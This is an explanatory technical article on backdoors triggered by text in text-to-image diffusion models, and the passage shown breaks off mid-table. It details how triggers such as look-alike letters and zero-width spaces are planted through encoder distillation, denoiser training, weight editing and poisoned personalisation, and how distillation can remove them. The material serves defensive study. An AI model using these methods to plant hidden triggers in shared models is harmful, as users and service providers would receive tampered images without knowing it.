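# Text-trigger backdoors in text-to-image diffusion models and their removal by knowledge distillation

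## What is a backdoor trigger in a text-to-image model?

A text-to-image model generates a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Researchers have studied Stable Diffusion, public since 2022, more than most other such models because anyone can download its weights (the numbers learned in training), change them and share the changed copy. Someone who does this can add a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a particular character, word or phrase, called the trigger. On all other prompts, the copy seems to work normally.

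Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2022) built an early example in *Rickrolling the Artist*. They altered only the part of Stable Diffusion that reads the prompt. Given a prompt about boats on a lake, the model drew the scene as described, but when a Cyrillic "o" replaced a Latin "o", it drew the singer Rick Astley, a reference to the internet prank of making one of his music videos appear unexpectedly. The two letters look identical on a screen but have separate character codes in Unicode, the standard catalogue of written characters (U+043E for the Cyrillic letter and U+006F for the Latin one).

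### From prompt to picture

A single letter can do this because of how the system processes a prompt. *Text-to-Image Diffusion Models can be Easily Backdoored through Multimodal Data Poisoning* (Zhai, Pu and colleagues, 2023) describes Stable Diffusion as having three modules: a text encoder, an image encoder with its matching decoder, and a denoiser.

A tokenizer first splits the prompt into tokens (whole words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary) and pads the list to a fixed length. A word with a Cyrillic letter is split into different tokens from the same word in Latin letters, so the two prompts already differ before they reach the text encoder. The text encoder then turns the tokens into embeddings, one vector per token. Each vector also reflects the tokens before it, so a trigger near the start of a prompt can affect the vectors of all later tokens.

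Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues designed the method behind Stable Diffusion. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021), they trained the text encoder and the denoiser together. Stable Diffusion version 1 instead uses a fixed, pretrained encoder, CLIP ViT-L/14, according to its Hugging Face model card, *stable diffusion v1 1*. OpenAI trained CLIP to match images with their captions. Using an off-the-shelf encoder is convenient, but it also means that someone can replace the encoder with a tampered one without retraining the rest of the model.

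The denoiser never handles pixels. The image encoder first compresses a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a much smaller array, its latent, with 64 by 64 positions and four numbers at each. During training, the procedure adds random noise to the latent of a real image, and the denoiser learns to predict that noise. With $z$ for the latent, the noising formula that Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Sentinel*, give is

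$$z_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,z_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $z_0$ is the latent of the training image, and $z_t$ is its noisy version at step $t$, where $t$ runs from 1 to $T$. The noise $\epsilon$ is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. The factor $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of $\alpha_1$ to $\alpha_t$, which a preset schedule assigns to the steps. It lies between 0 and 1 and falls as $t$ rises, so almost nothing of the image remains at step $T$. When $\bar\alpha_t$ is 0.25, the noisy latent is 0.5 times $z_0$ plus about 0.87 times $\epsilon$.

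The denoiser learns by making the following quantity, the noise-prediction loss, as small as it can:

$$L=\mathbb{E}_{z_0,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The denoiser $\epsilon_\theta$, with weights $\theta$, takes the noisy latent, the step number and the caption embeddings $c$, and predicts the noise. The double bars with the exponent denote the sum, over all entries, of the squared difference between the true and predicted noise. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over training images, captions, noise samples and steps. This loss doesn't distinguish honest caption-image pairs from malicious ones, so the same training that teaches a model to draw dogs can also teach it to draw an attacker's logo.

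To generate a picture, the system starts from pure noise. The denoiser predicts the noise, a sampling rule removes some of it, and the two repeat this over many steps until the image decoder turns the finished latent into pixels. At each step the denoiser in fact makes two predictions, one with the prompt and one with an empty prompt $\varnothing$, and the sampler combines them:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)+g\,\bigl(\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,\varnothing)\bigr)$$

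The guidance scale $g$ is at least 1. Larger values exaggerate whatever difference the prompt makes, and that includes the difference a trigger makes.

### Cross-attention

In Stable Diffusion 1.x the denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again. The text enters it through cross-attention layers. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes their parts: the image features serve as queries and the text embeddings as keys and values, at several resolutions of the network. Rombach and colleagues write the operation as

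$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right)V$$

$Q$ contains one query vector for each image position, $K$ and $V$ contain one key vector and one value vector for each token, and $d$ is the dimension of a key vector. Multiplying queries by keys gives a score for every pair of position and token. The softmax divides the exponential of each score by the sum of the exponentials at that position. The result is a table of weights, $M$. *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (Hertz, Mokady and colleagues, 2022) defines the cell $M_{ij}$ as the weight of token $j$ at pixel $i$. The layer's output at each position is the average of the value vectors, weighted by $M$.

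Take an invented case with three tokens and two image positions, one on the hull of a boat and one on open water. Suppose the scores for "boats", "on" and "lake" are 2, 0 and 1 at the hull, and 1, 0 and 2 on the water. The softmax gives these weights:

| Image position | "boats" | "on" | "lake" | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hull | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.00 |
| Water | 0.24 | 0.09 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

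The cross-attention map of "boats" is its column, with entries 0.67 and 0.24. In a real model, the column has an entry for every position and can be viewed as a greyscale picture that is bright where the boat is. Only the rows must sum to one.

Adding a trigger token with a score of 3 at the hull, with the other scores held fixed for simplicity, changes the weights there to 0.24 for "boats", 0.03 for "on", 0.09 for "lake" and 0.64 for the trigger. The weights must sum to 1, so the other words' weights fall when the trigger is added. For the same reason, a repair that lowers the trigger's weight must raise the weight of at least one other token.

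Hertz and colleagues showed how much a picture's composition depends on these maps. They used Google's Imagen model to generate a picture of a lemon cake, then changed the prompt to other kinds of cake while forcing the model to reuse the lemon cake's maps. The new pictures kept the original composition. When they reused only the random starting noise and let the model compute new maps, the new cakes had a structure hardly related to the original.

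### What counts as a backdoor

Vaithinathan Aravindan, Jha and colleagues (2025), in *Sealing The Backdoor*, give a formal definition of a successful attack. Write $f_\theta$ for the clean model and $f_{\theta'}$ for the tampered one, $p$ for a clean prompt and $p\oplus\rho$ for the triggered prompt, which is the same prompt with the trigger $\rho$ in it. Let $m$ be the backdoor target, that is, whatever the attacker wants drawn. The attack succeeds if

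$$P\bigl(m\in f_{\theta'}(p\oplus\rho)\bigr)\approx1\quad\text{and}\quad\mathcal{L}\bigl(f_\theta(p),f_{\theta'}(p)\bigr)<\delta$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far apart two outputs are and $\delta$ is a small number. So triggered prompts almost always yield the target, and clean prompts yield almost what they did before.

Both conditions are ideals that backdoors may not fully meet. The best patch backdoor of Zhai and colleagues produced its target on 98.8% of triggered prompts, but their watercolour backdoor did so on only 60.1%. Backdoors can also affect clean prompts. When Zhai and colleagues used the phrase "I love diffusion" as a trigger, prompts containing only some of those words also produced the attacker's patch, and they had to change the training to stop it. Someone who downloads a model may also be unable to check the clean-prompt condition, because it compares the copy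 with an untampered original that they may not have.

A backdoor requires somebody to have changed the model's weights beforehand, whereas a jailbreak prompt is a wording that gets forbidden output from an unaltered model. Jailbreak prompts belong with adversarial examples, which are inputs that an attacker crafts after training is over. A rough test is to run the suspicious prompt on a clean copy of the model, where a jailbreak should still work but a backdoor trigger should have little effect. The trigger may still have some effect, because even a single non-Latin character can bias the images of a model that nobody has tampered with. Earlier findings of this bias gave Struppek and colleagues the idea for their attack.

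Backdoors are harder to separate from data poisoning. Poisoning means corrupting the training data, and it may make a model wrong about one dog breed on every input, with no trigger. Struppek and colleagues treat backdoors as a special case of targeted poisoning, and *Trustworthy Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024), a survey, includes the poisoned dataset in its definition. That is too narrow, because EvilEdit, an attack described by Wang and colleagues, plants a backdoor by directly editing a small number of cross-attention weights, with no data or training. It seems better to define a backdoor by what the model does, as the two conditions do, and to treat poisoning as one way to create one.

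### Kinds of trigger and target

The Cyrillic "o" is a homoglyph, a character that looks like another one. *Dynamic Attention Analysis for Backdoor Detection in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) lists other homoglyphs from its experiments, including an Armenian letter that replaces "o" and makes the model draw ducks in a river. Zhai and colleagues mostly used the zero-width space, which takes up no room on the screen and has no meaning but still reaches the text encoder. Emojis and acronyms also work as triggers. Some attackers use a rare string that no user would type by accident, such as "mignneko", while others use a common word like "latte" or a whole phrase.

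The survey calls an attack "visible" when the attacker adds a character to the prompt, and "invisible" when the trigger is a word that was already in the prompt. These terms can mislead, because a zero-width space counts as visible. The distinction still matters, since an added character gives a filter something to look for and a word like "latte" does not. *Dynamic Attention Analysis* also includes triggers that are sentence patterns, where no single token is the trigger. In one example, a preposition, an article, a noun, a verb and a noun, in that order, produce an image of a blond woman in a hat near a beach.

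Targets differ in how much of the user's request the image still follows. A patch target changes only a small part of the image. Zhai and colleagues placed a square of 128 by 128 pixels, showing a landscape, a letter M or a line-drawn face, in the upper left corner, where it covered one sixteenth of a 512-pixel image. A style target keeps the subject but changes how it is rendered, for example as a black-and-white photograph. An object target replaces one thing with another. In one experiment by Zhai and colleagues, the trigger turned a dog into a cat. It also turned a "puppy" into a kitten, although "puppy" had not been in the training prompts. Wang and colleagues use the term "target-replacement attack" when the trigger includes an ordinary word whose meaning the attack overwrites, as when "tq dog" produces a zebra. A whole-scene target, such as Rick Astley, replaces all or nearly all of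 what the prompt asked for. Struppek and colleagues sometimes had to change more than one letter to remove every trace of the original request.

*Tuning Just Enough* (Chen, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) adds actions to the list. These attacks keep the figures but change what they do to each other. *BackdoorDM* (2025), a benchmark, sorts many of the same attacks by whether they amount to adding, deleting or replacing content in the prompt.

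### Who could plant one, and who would be harmed

Anyone who controls a model's training or distributes its weights can plant a backdoor. Zhai and colleagues consider a company that outsources training to a dishonest contractor, and a user who downloads a pretrained model that an attacker has released as clean. Struppek and colleagues assume a weaker attacker, who alters a public text encoder and offers it under a web address that resembles the real one, without knowing what system the victim will use it in. According to *Trigger without Trace* (2025), millions of users share and download trained image models on open platforms.

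The victim may be several steps removed from the attacker. In the scenario of Wang and colleagues, an attacker uploads a tampered model, and a service provider fine-tunes it on private data and puts it online for customers to generate images. Fine-tuning may not remove the backdoor. Zhai and colleagues trained one of their tampered models for a further 10,000 steps on ordinary data, and the patch still appeared.

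Someone also has to put the trigger into a prompt. Attackers who type it themselves may want to get past a filter, using a harmless-looking prompt that contains the trigger to produce a pornographic image. The provider is then harmed. To reach other people, attackers need a way to get the trigger into those people's prompts. Chen and colleagues point to prompts that users copy from untrusted sources, and to prompt-writing tools that can leave a rare string in the text they rewrite. If the trigger is an everyday word, users will type it themselves. They might then get violent images, propaganda, or pictures biased against some group, without ever recognising the bias as tampering. Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues add the commercial risk of a trademarked logo appearing in a client's artwork.

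Newer models can still be backdoored. Stable Diffusion 3 uses three text encoders and FLUX uses two, but Chen and colleagues inserted a backdoor into Stable Diffusion 3 by tuning fewer than 0.2% of its encoder parameters.

The published attacks are experiments, and the harms they describe are hypothetical. No case of a backdoored text-to-image model being used against real people appears to be on public record. IBM Research's *AI diffusion models can be tricked into generating manipulated images*, which covers backdoors with visual triggers, is typical. The outputs in its experiments were harmless, and it describes real-world damage only as something that could happen. The lack of a known case is only weak reassurance, since victims of a backdoor that works well have little reason to report it.

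### Distillation, unlearning and the measures of success

The repairs use two general techniques. One is knowledge distillation, which trains one model, the student, to copy the outputs of another, the teacher. It is usually used to save resources, since a small student can keep much of a large teacher's performance. But the teacher need not be larger, or even a different network. Attackers use distillation too. Struppek and colleagues trained their tampered encoder as the student of a clean one.

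Machine unlearning removes the influence of particular training data from a trained model, for example when a person asks a company to delete their records. In image models, researchers more often try to remove a concept, such as nudity or an artist's style, and call this concept erasure. Unlearning could also remove the link between a trigger and its target.

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered prompts that produce the backdoor target. Zhai and colleagues trained a separate image classifier for each type of backdoor to decide whether an image counts as the target. Struppek and colleagues avoided the measure because they considered success in image generation more a matter of quality than a yes or no. For repairs, Vaithinathan Aravindan and colleagues report removal accuracy, the share of triggered prompts that give clean images afterwards, with people judging whether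 the patch or style is present. Removal accuracy should be reported with the share of triggered prompts that gave clean images before the repair. For example, the black-and-white backdoor of Zhai and colleagues had an ASR of 75.7%, so about a quarter of triggered prompts would count as clean before any repair.

FID, the Fréchet Inception Distance, checks whether a model still draws well on clean prompts. An image-recognition network turns each picture into a vector of features, and FID compares the real pictures with the generated ones as two clouds of points:

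$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert_2^2+\mathrm{Tr}\!\left(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

The vectors $\mu_r$ and $\mu_g$ are the averages of the real and generated features, the covariance matrices $\Sigma_r$ and $\Sigma_g$ describe how the features spread and vary together, and $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower FID is better. Zhai and colleagues found very little change, with a score of 12.97 for the clean model and between 12.75 and 13.44 for the backdoored ones. Scores are comparable only within one study. Struppek and colleagues also used Stable Diffusion v1.4 and 10,000 captions from the same collection of photographs, but their clean model scored 17.05. FID is also computed over the whole set of images, so it can miss damage to a handful of prompts.

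CLIP-IQA scores how good an image looks without needing a reference image. It uses CLIP to estimate whether the image is closer to a description such as "good photo" or to its opposite. The score doesn't depend on the user's prompt, so a good-looking picture of a zebra scores well even if the user asked for a dog.

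## How are triggers planted in the text encoder or the denoiser?

An attacker has to make the trigger produce the target without changing the model's behaviour on other prompts. Most published attacks minimise a weighted sum of two losses, one for each aim. They differ in which model weights they change and in whether the target comes from images or from a clean copy of the model. This source matters for repairs because an attack that copies a clean model's output is already a form of distillation.

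### Training a tampered text encoder

Struppek and colleagues start with two identical copies of CLIP's text encoder. One copy, the teacher $E$, stays frozen. The other, the student $\tilde E$, becomes the tampered encoder. For a set $X$ of ordinary prompts $p$, the backdoor loss is

$$L_{\text{backdoor}}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{p\in X}d\bigl(E(q),\tilde E(p\oplus\rho)\bigr)$$

Here $q$ is a prompt that describes the target, and $d$ measures how far apart two embeddings are. Struppek and colleagues used the negative cosine similarity, which is lowest when the two vectors point in the same direction. Other distances worked about as well.

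Suppose $p$ is "a boat on a lake" and $q$ is "a photo of Rick Astley dancing". The teacher encodes $q$, the student encodes $p$ with a Cyrillic "o" in it, and training changes the student's weights until its output is close to the teacher's. The denoiser, whose weights are unchanged, then receives nearly the same embeddings as it would for $q$ and generates an image of Rick Astley. The training uses only text, because the teacher can produce a target embedding for any prompt.

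A utility loss keeps the student close to the teacher on a separate batch $X'$ of clean prompts:

$$L_{\text{utility}}=\frac{1}{|X'|}\sum_{w\in X'}d\bigl(E(w),\tilde E(w)\bigr)$$

The attacker minimises the weighted sum

$$L=L_{\text{utility}}+\beta\,L_{\text{backdoor}}$$

where $\beta$ sets how much the backdoor counts relative to normal behaviour.

There are two kinds of attack, depending on $q$. In a target-prompt attack, $q$ is the same sentence for every $p$, so the trigger overrides the whole request. In a target-attribute attack, the trigger is in one word, and $q$ is the original prompt with that word replaced by an attribute. For example, if the prompt is "a lake at dawn, photo" and the last word contains a Cyrillic "o", $q$ might be "a lake at dawn, watercolor painting", which keeps the lake but changes the style. Ordinary words can also be triggers. Struppek and colleagues attached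 extra attributes to the word "male" and remapped the names of politicians to other people. The attack sometimes failed to change the appearance of celebrities with very distinctive looks.

They also trained encoders without the utility loss to see what each loss contributes. The similarities below are cosines, where 1 means the same direction. The last column shows how often the encoder, paired with CLIP's clean image encoder, picked the right label for photographs in ImageNet, a standard labelled dataset.

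| Encoder | Triggered prompts compared with target | Clean prompts compared with clean encoder | FID | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.22 | 1.00 | 17.05 | 69.8% |
| Both losses | 0.89 | 0.98 | 17.54 | 69.2% |
| Backdoor loss only | 0.99 | 0.27 | 155.49 | 2.2% |

With both losses, the backdoor barely affects clean prompts, where similarity is 0.98. Without the utility loss, that similarity falls to 0.27 and the encoder is useless. This is close to the 0.22 that a clean encoder gives between unrelated prompts and the target, so the backdoored encoder has probably learned to produce something like the target for every prompt, with or without the trigger. The utility loss therefore makes the backdoor depend on the trigger. Because similarity is still below 1 with both losses, there may be some semantic drift, a shift in how the encoder represents prompts that contain no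 trigger.

Struppek and colleagues put up to 32 backdoors in one encoder, each with its own trigger character. With attribute targets, adding more backdoors hardly changed the measurements. With target prompts, it made the triggered embeddings less tightly grouped and slightly lowered ImageNet accuracy. The paper is inconsistent about what else fell. According to the main text, it was the similarity on clean prompts, which would mean more damage to ordinary use, but a figure caption gives it as the similarity to the target, which would mean a weaker attack. With 32 backdoors in place, the images still showed the targets, and FID improved.

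They also put an encoder with 32 backdoors, unchanged, into an image search engine. They searched 32 times for an oil painting of a boat on a lake, varying only one character, and the engine returned pictures close to the 32 hidden targets. The searches used no denoiser, which confirms that this kind of backdoor lies entirely in the encoder and still works when the encoder is moved to another system.

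### Editing the encoder's weights

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *TWIST*, get a similar result by changing a single layer of the encoder. The layer multiplies each incoming vector $x$ by a matrix $W$. The attack adds a very simple matrix, the product of a column vector $u$ and a row vector $v^\top$, so that the output becomes

$$W'x=Wx+(v^\top x)\,u$$

For most inputs, $v^\top x$ should be close to zero, so the layer behaves as before. For the trigger word, here "dog", it is large, and the output shifts along $u$. The attacker tunes this shift so that the encoder's final output for "dog", in a variety of sentences, matches a clean teacher encoder's embedding of "cat". A penalty on the size of the change replaces the utility loss.

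Li and colleagues' method, which they call training-free, uses no training data but adjusts weights step by step to reduce the distance to a teacher's output, so it is distillation on a very small scale. It changes about 2.4 million weights, compared with 123 million in Struppek and colleagues' attack. In Li and colleagues' tests, it succeeded on an average of 91% of triggered prompts, and FID rose from 23.80 to 24.17. It also worked on FLUX, which has a different type of text encoder, with a success rate of 95% but a larger rise in FID, from 29.48 to 32.75.

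When the trigger is the word "dog", anyone who asks for a dog gets a cat. Li and colleagues also tested an asterisk after the word as the trigger, so that "dog" alone still produces a dog. The ordinary-word version is easier to notice, but users might miss a less obvious swap. In one of Li and colleagues' examples, the prompt "a cola" produces only one company's product.

Users often attach LoRA adapters, small downloadable sets of extra weights that give a model a new style or subject. The dog-to-cat backdoor's success rate averaged 88% across five adapters unrelated to dogs and 64% across five dog-related ones, one of which stopped the backdoor completely. A user might therefore disable a backdoor by accident, but not reliably.

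### Training the denoiser

A denoiser-side attack leaves the text encoder alone and changes how the denoiser responds to its output. Zhai and colleagues named their version BadT2I and built it for three kinds of target. All three share a loss that protects clean prompts. With $\hat\epsilon$ for a frozen, clean copy of the U-Net, it is

$$L_{\text{reg}}=\mathbb{E}_{z,c,\epsilon,t}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)-\hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

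The student and the clean copy receive the same noisy latent, step number and caption, and the student learns to predict the same noise as the clean copy. This has the same purpose as the utility loss of Struppek and colleagues, but it compares noise predictions instead of text embeddings. The full loss is $\lambda L_{\text{backdoor}}+(1-\lambda)L_{\text{reg}}$, with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1.

For a patch target, the backdoor loss has no teacher. It is the ordinary noise-prediction loss, on images with the patch pasted in and captions with the trigger added:

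$$L_{\text{patch}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z^{\text{patch}}_t,t,c_\rho)-\epsilon\rVert_2^2\right]$$

Here $c_\rho$ is the embedding of the triggered caption.

For a style target, the clean copy supplies the answer instead:

$$L_{\text{style}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c_\rho)-\hat\epsilon(z_t,t,c_{\text{style}})\rVert_2^2\right]$$

The teacher receives the caption with words such as "oil painting" added, while the student receives the same caption with the trigger, an invisible character, in place of those words. The student learns to respond to this character as the clean model responds to "oil painting". The attacker needs no oil paintings as training data, since the clean model can already generate images in that style.

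The object target works in much the same way, except that the student's caption is rewritten. For a picture of a cat captioned "a cat on a sofa", the teacher receives the noisy picture with its true caption. The student receives the same noisy picture with "a dog on a sofa" plus the trigger, and must match the teacher's prediction. $L_{\text{reg}}$, applied to pictures of dogs with their true captions, preserves what the student generates for "dog" without the trigger. Zhai and colleagues used a teacher because they had only a small set of pictures, and a model trained directly on a small set tends to memorise it.

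Each of the three patch targets succeeded on at least 88.5% of triggered prompts, compared with 65.8% for turning dogs into cats and 73.0% for turning motorbikes into bicycles. The style targets had rates similar to those of the object changes. Because the targets differ as well as the planting method, these results don't show that distillation is a weaker way to plant a backdoor. Zhai and colleagues attribute the gap to diffusion models picking up pixel patterns faster than changes of meaning.

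The patch attack had better FID scores than plain poisoning, which mixes patched images into the training data without using a clean copy of the model to preserve its output on other prompts. The patch attack, which does use a clean copy, also reproduced the patch more accurately, so protecting clean prompts apparently did not weaken the backdoor.

Chou, Chen and Ho (2023), in *VillanDiffusion*, use no teacher at all. Their loss for text triggers is the ordinary noise-prediction loss counted twice:

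$$L=\eta_c\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t,c)\rVert^2+\eta_p\,\lVert\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(y_t,t,c_\rho)\rVert^2$$

The term weighted by $\eta_c$ uses a normal training image and its caption. The term weighted by $\eta_p$ uses the triggered caption and $y_t$, the noisy version of one fixed picture chosen by the attacker. The trigger should make the model generate that picture regardless of the rest of the caption. In the experiments, the picture was of a hacker or a cat.

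Because the text encoder stays frozen, this attack can only exploit differences that the encoder already makes between clean and triggered captions. Chou and colleagues used cosine similarity to compare each caption's embeddings with and without the trigger. As the similarity increased, the model's responses to clean and triggered captions became more alike, until it produced the target about as often for both. The rare string "mignneko" changed the embeddings a lot and worked on both their face and Pokémon datasets. The word "anonymous" worked on the faces but did badly on the Pokémon captions, where it hardly changed the embeddings.

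This gives attackers a reason to choose strange triggers, which are easier for people to spot. *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Dai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing attacks for depending on unnatural prompts that are hard to read. The criticism applies to attacks that use "mignneko" but not to those that use "dog" or "male".

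### Backdoors from a few photographs

Personalisation methods teach a model a specific subject, such as a user's own dog, from a handful of photographs. The user pairs the photographs with a phrase like "[V] dog", where "[V]" is a made-up identifier, and can then use that phrase to request the dog in new scenes. Huang, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Personalization as a Shortcut for Few-Shot Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, turn this into an attack by supplying photographs that don't match the phrase. If the photographs paired with "[V] dog" show a pink backpack, the model learns to draw that backpack. The target can be one specific object or person, whereas the object backdoor of Zhai and colleagues produces cats in general. Huang and colleagues consider a specific target more dangerous, because a picture of a particular president can do more harm than a picture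 of a generic person.

Two well-known personalisation methods create quite different backdoors. One of them, Textual Inversion, adds a new token to the text encoder's vocabulary and learns an embedding for it, while the denoiser stays frozen. A prompt without the new token can't trigger the backdoor, because the token's embedding never reaches the denoiser. The new token can also look harmless. For example, an attacker can register "beautiful dog" as a single token with its own embedding, while "dog" alone keeps its original embedding.

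DreamBooth instead keeps the existing tokens and the text encoder, and trains the denoiser. If the attacker pairs "[V] dog" with pictures of a car, the embedding of the phrase still contains the ordinary word "dog", to which the denoiser already responds strongly. According to Huang and colleagues, the two associations compete, so the model sometimes draws the car and sometimes various dogs. They found this version less reliable than the one with a new token.

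When Li and colleagues retested a personalisation attack, it succeeded on 74.6% of triggered prompts and raised FID by 4.69, the largest rise among the attacks they compared. The attack changed 860 million weights, roughly the whole U-Net, so they evidently tested the DreamBooth version. Their results are therefore weak evidence about the version that uses a new token, which appears safer.

### Editing the cross-attention weights

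EvilEdit changes the denoiser without training it. A cross-attention layer makes its keys and values by multiplying each token's embedding by two matrices, $W_K$ and $W_V$. The attack replaces them with edited matrices, chosen so that

$$W'_K\,c_{\text{trigger}}\approx W_K\,c_{\text{target}}\quad\text{and}\quad W'_V\,c_{\text{trigger}}\approx W_V\,c_{\text{target}}$$

If the trigger is "dog" and the target is "zebra", the edited layer computes nearly the same keys and values for "dog" as the clean layer did for "zebra". The text encoder still represents "dog" correctly, and the substitution happens when the denoiser processes the encoder's output. The layer's key and value matrices also process every other word, so the edit has to change their outputs for those words as little as possible.

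Wang, Guo and colleagues (2024) report that *EvilEdit* takes less than a second, changes 2.2% of the parameters and succeeds on up to 100% of triggered prompts. But Li and colleagues found in their comparison that it succeeded on only 12.75% of triggered prompts on average, and never turned a dog into a cat on Stable Diffusion 1.5. They suspect that editing the attention matrices alone generalises poorly from one target to another.

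Both figures warrant caution, because "up to 100%" describes the best case and Li and colleagues were testing a competitor to their own method. Their version of the Struppek attack succeeded on 91% of dog prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5 but on none with version 2.1, so some of the zeros may come from how they set up the older attacks. EvilEdit probably works well for some pairs of trigger and target and badly for others.

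Several of the attacks above take little time, including some that fine-tune the model's weights. *STEDiff* (2026), by contrast, describes backdoor attacks as typically needing a lot of time and memory because of such fine-tuning. Li and colleagues measured one second for EvilEdit, 25 seconds for TWIST, 53 seconds for the attack of Struppek and colleagues and about two minutes for personalisation. The patch backdoor of Zhai and colleagues took longer, but no more than two hours.

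### Planting and removing with the same loss

Several of these attacks have the same form. Write $T$ for a frozen teacher, $S$ for the student and $d$ for a distance between their outputs, which may be text embeddings or noise predictions. Leaving out the weights, the loss is

$$L=d\bigl(S(p\oplus\rho),T(q)\bigr)+d\bigl(S(p),T(p)\bigr)$$

In an attack, $q$ describes the target. Setting $q$ to the clean prompt $p$ instead turns the same loss into a repair, because it trains the student to respond to the triggered prompt as the teacher responds to the clean one. The encoder attack of Struppek and colleagues and the object and style backdoors of Zhai and colleagues fit this form directly. TWIST keeps the part that copies a teacher and replaces the rest with a limit on the size of the edit. EvilEdit uses no training, but its edited matrices must still reproduce values supplied by the clean ones.

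The patch backdoor, VillanDiffusion and the personalisation attacks take their targets from images. This should not change the form of the repair, which copies the clean output and can be done without knowing the target. The repair requires the trigger and a teacher model whose output on the clean prompt can be trusted. Attackers have both because they choose the trigger and usually begin with a clean model, but someone who has downloaded a tampered copy may have neither.

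Struppek and colleagues also used their attack to remove unwanted content. They used words associated with nudity as triggers and an empty string as the target, so that the encoder treated the words as if they were absent. The model stopped producing nude images for those words, but a prompt about taking a shower could still lead to one. This kind of training changes the response to the words it includes, but other prompts can still produce the same picture.

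Zhai and colleagues found that further training on ordinary images left their patch backdoor in place unless some captions included the trigger. When they added the trigger to the start of some captions, where it had been during the attack, the patch soon disappeared. The backdoor weakened only gradually when they put the trigger at random positions instead. They used the ordinary noise-prediction loss and no teacher, so distillation isn't the only way to undo a backdoor.

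Replaced concepts are harder to repair than invisible-character triggers because the trigger word has a meaning that the repair must preserve. If the trigger is "dog", deleting it from the prompt also deletes the user's request, whereas an invisible character can lose its effect without changing what the user asked for. The table's last column describes what happens to the wording of a triggered prompt when the attack succeeds.

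| Attack | Altered component | Trigger | Target | Does the original meaning survive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rickrolling, target prompt | Text encoder | Look-alike letter or emoji | Whole scene | No, the target overrides the prompt |
| Rickrolling, target attribute | Text encoder | Look-alike letter or ordinary word | Style, attribute or identity | The rest of the prompt survives; the trigger word survives only if the attacker includes it in the target |
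| TWIST | One layer of the text encoder | Ordinary word, or an added symbol | Object or style | No, the triggered word takes on the target's meaning |
| BadT2I, patch | Denoiser | Zero-width space or phrase | Patch in a corner | Yes, outside the patch |
| BadT2I, object | Denoiser | Zero-width space before a prompt naming the object | Another object | The named object changes; the rest survives |
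| BadT2I, style | Denoiser | Zero-width space | Style | Yes, apart from the style |
| VillanDiffusion | Denoiser, through added LoRA weights | Rare string, word or emoji at the end | One fixed picture | No, the picture replaces the whole request |
| Textual Inversion | Text encoder, through a new token | New identifier or a phrase made into one token | Specific object or person | Not for the phrase; its separate words keep their meaning |
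| DreamBooth | Denoiser | Phrase made of existing tokens | Specific object or person | Partly, since the old meaning sometimes wins |
| EvilEdit | Key and value matrices in the denoiser | Word or phrase | Another object | No, the trigger takes on the target's meaning |

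## What does a backdoor change in the text encoder?

An attacker trains the text encoder to change the embeddings of prompts that contain the trigger. This training can also change the embeddings of prompts without the trigger, especially prompts related to the target. Researchers have measured the intended change since 2022, but the main evidence for the unintended change dates from February 2026.

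### Triggered prompts end up close together

In a target-prompt attack, the encoder has to give very different prompts nearly the same embedding when they contain the trigger. "A boat on a lake" and "a dog on a sofa" normally have quite different embeddings, but with the trigger added, both embeddings should be close to that of the target prompt.

Struppek and colleagues measured this in two ways. The target similarity, the average cosine between a triggered prompt and the target, shows whether triggered prompts reach the right place. The z-score shows whether they have become similar to one another. Struppek and colleagues adapted it from a measure that Carlini and Terzis (2021) defined for images in *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*:

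$$z=\frac{\mu_{\text{triggered}}-\mu_{\text{clean}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{clean}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{triggered}}$ is the average similarity between pairs of different prompts that all contain the trigger, $\mu_{\text{clean}}$ is the average for the same prompts without it, and $\sigma^2_{\text{clean}}$ is the variance of the clean similarities across pairs. The backdoored encoder scored 101.94. The clean encoder scored 0.39, so a Cyrillic letter makes prompts slightly more alike even without a backdoor.

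The formula for this z-score divides by the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation, so a score of 102 does not mean an increase of 102 standard deviations. Suppose clean prompts have an average similarity of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the trigger raises the average to 0.9. The increase is 7 standard deviations, but the formula gives 0.7 divided by 0.01, or 70. Carlini and Terzis print the same formula, but their scores for a model with 30 million parameters, between 5.1 and 5.9, are about what dividing by the standard deviation would give. The z-scores in the two papers are therefore probably not on the same scale.

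Struppek and colleagues also varied $\beta$, the weight of the backdoor loss, so their results include encoders in which the triggered prompts have moved only part of the way toward the target prompt. The last column below gives a clean CLIP model's score for how well the images from triggered prompts match the target prompt. For comparison, images that clean Stable Diffusion made from the target prompts scored 0.303.

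| $\beta$ | z-score | Target similarity | Match between image and target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.157 |
| 0.001 | 16.23 | 0.35 | 0.190 |
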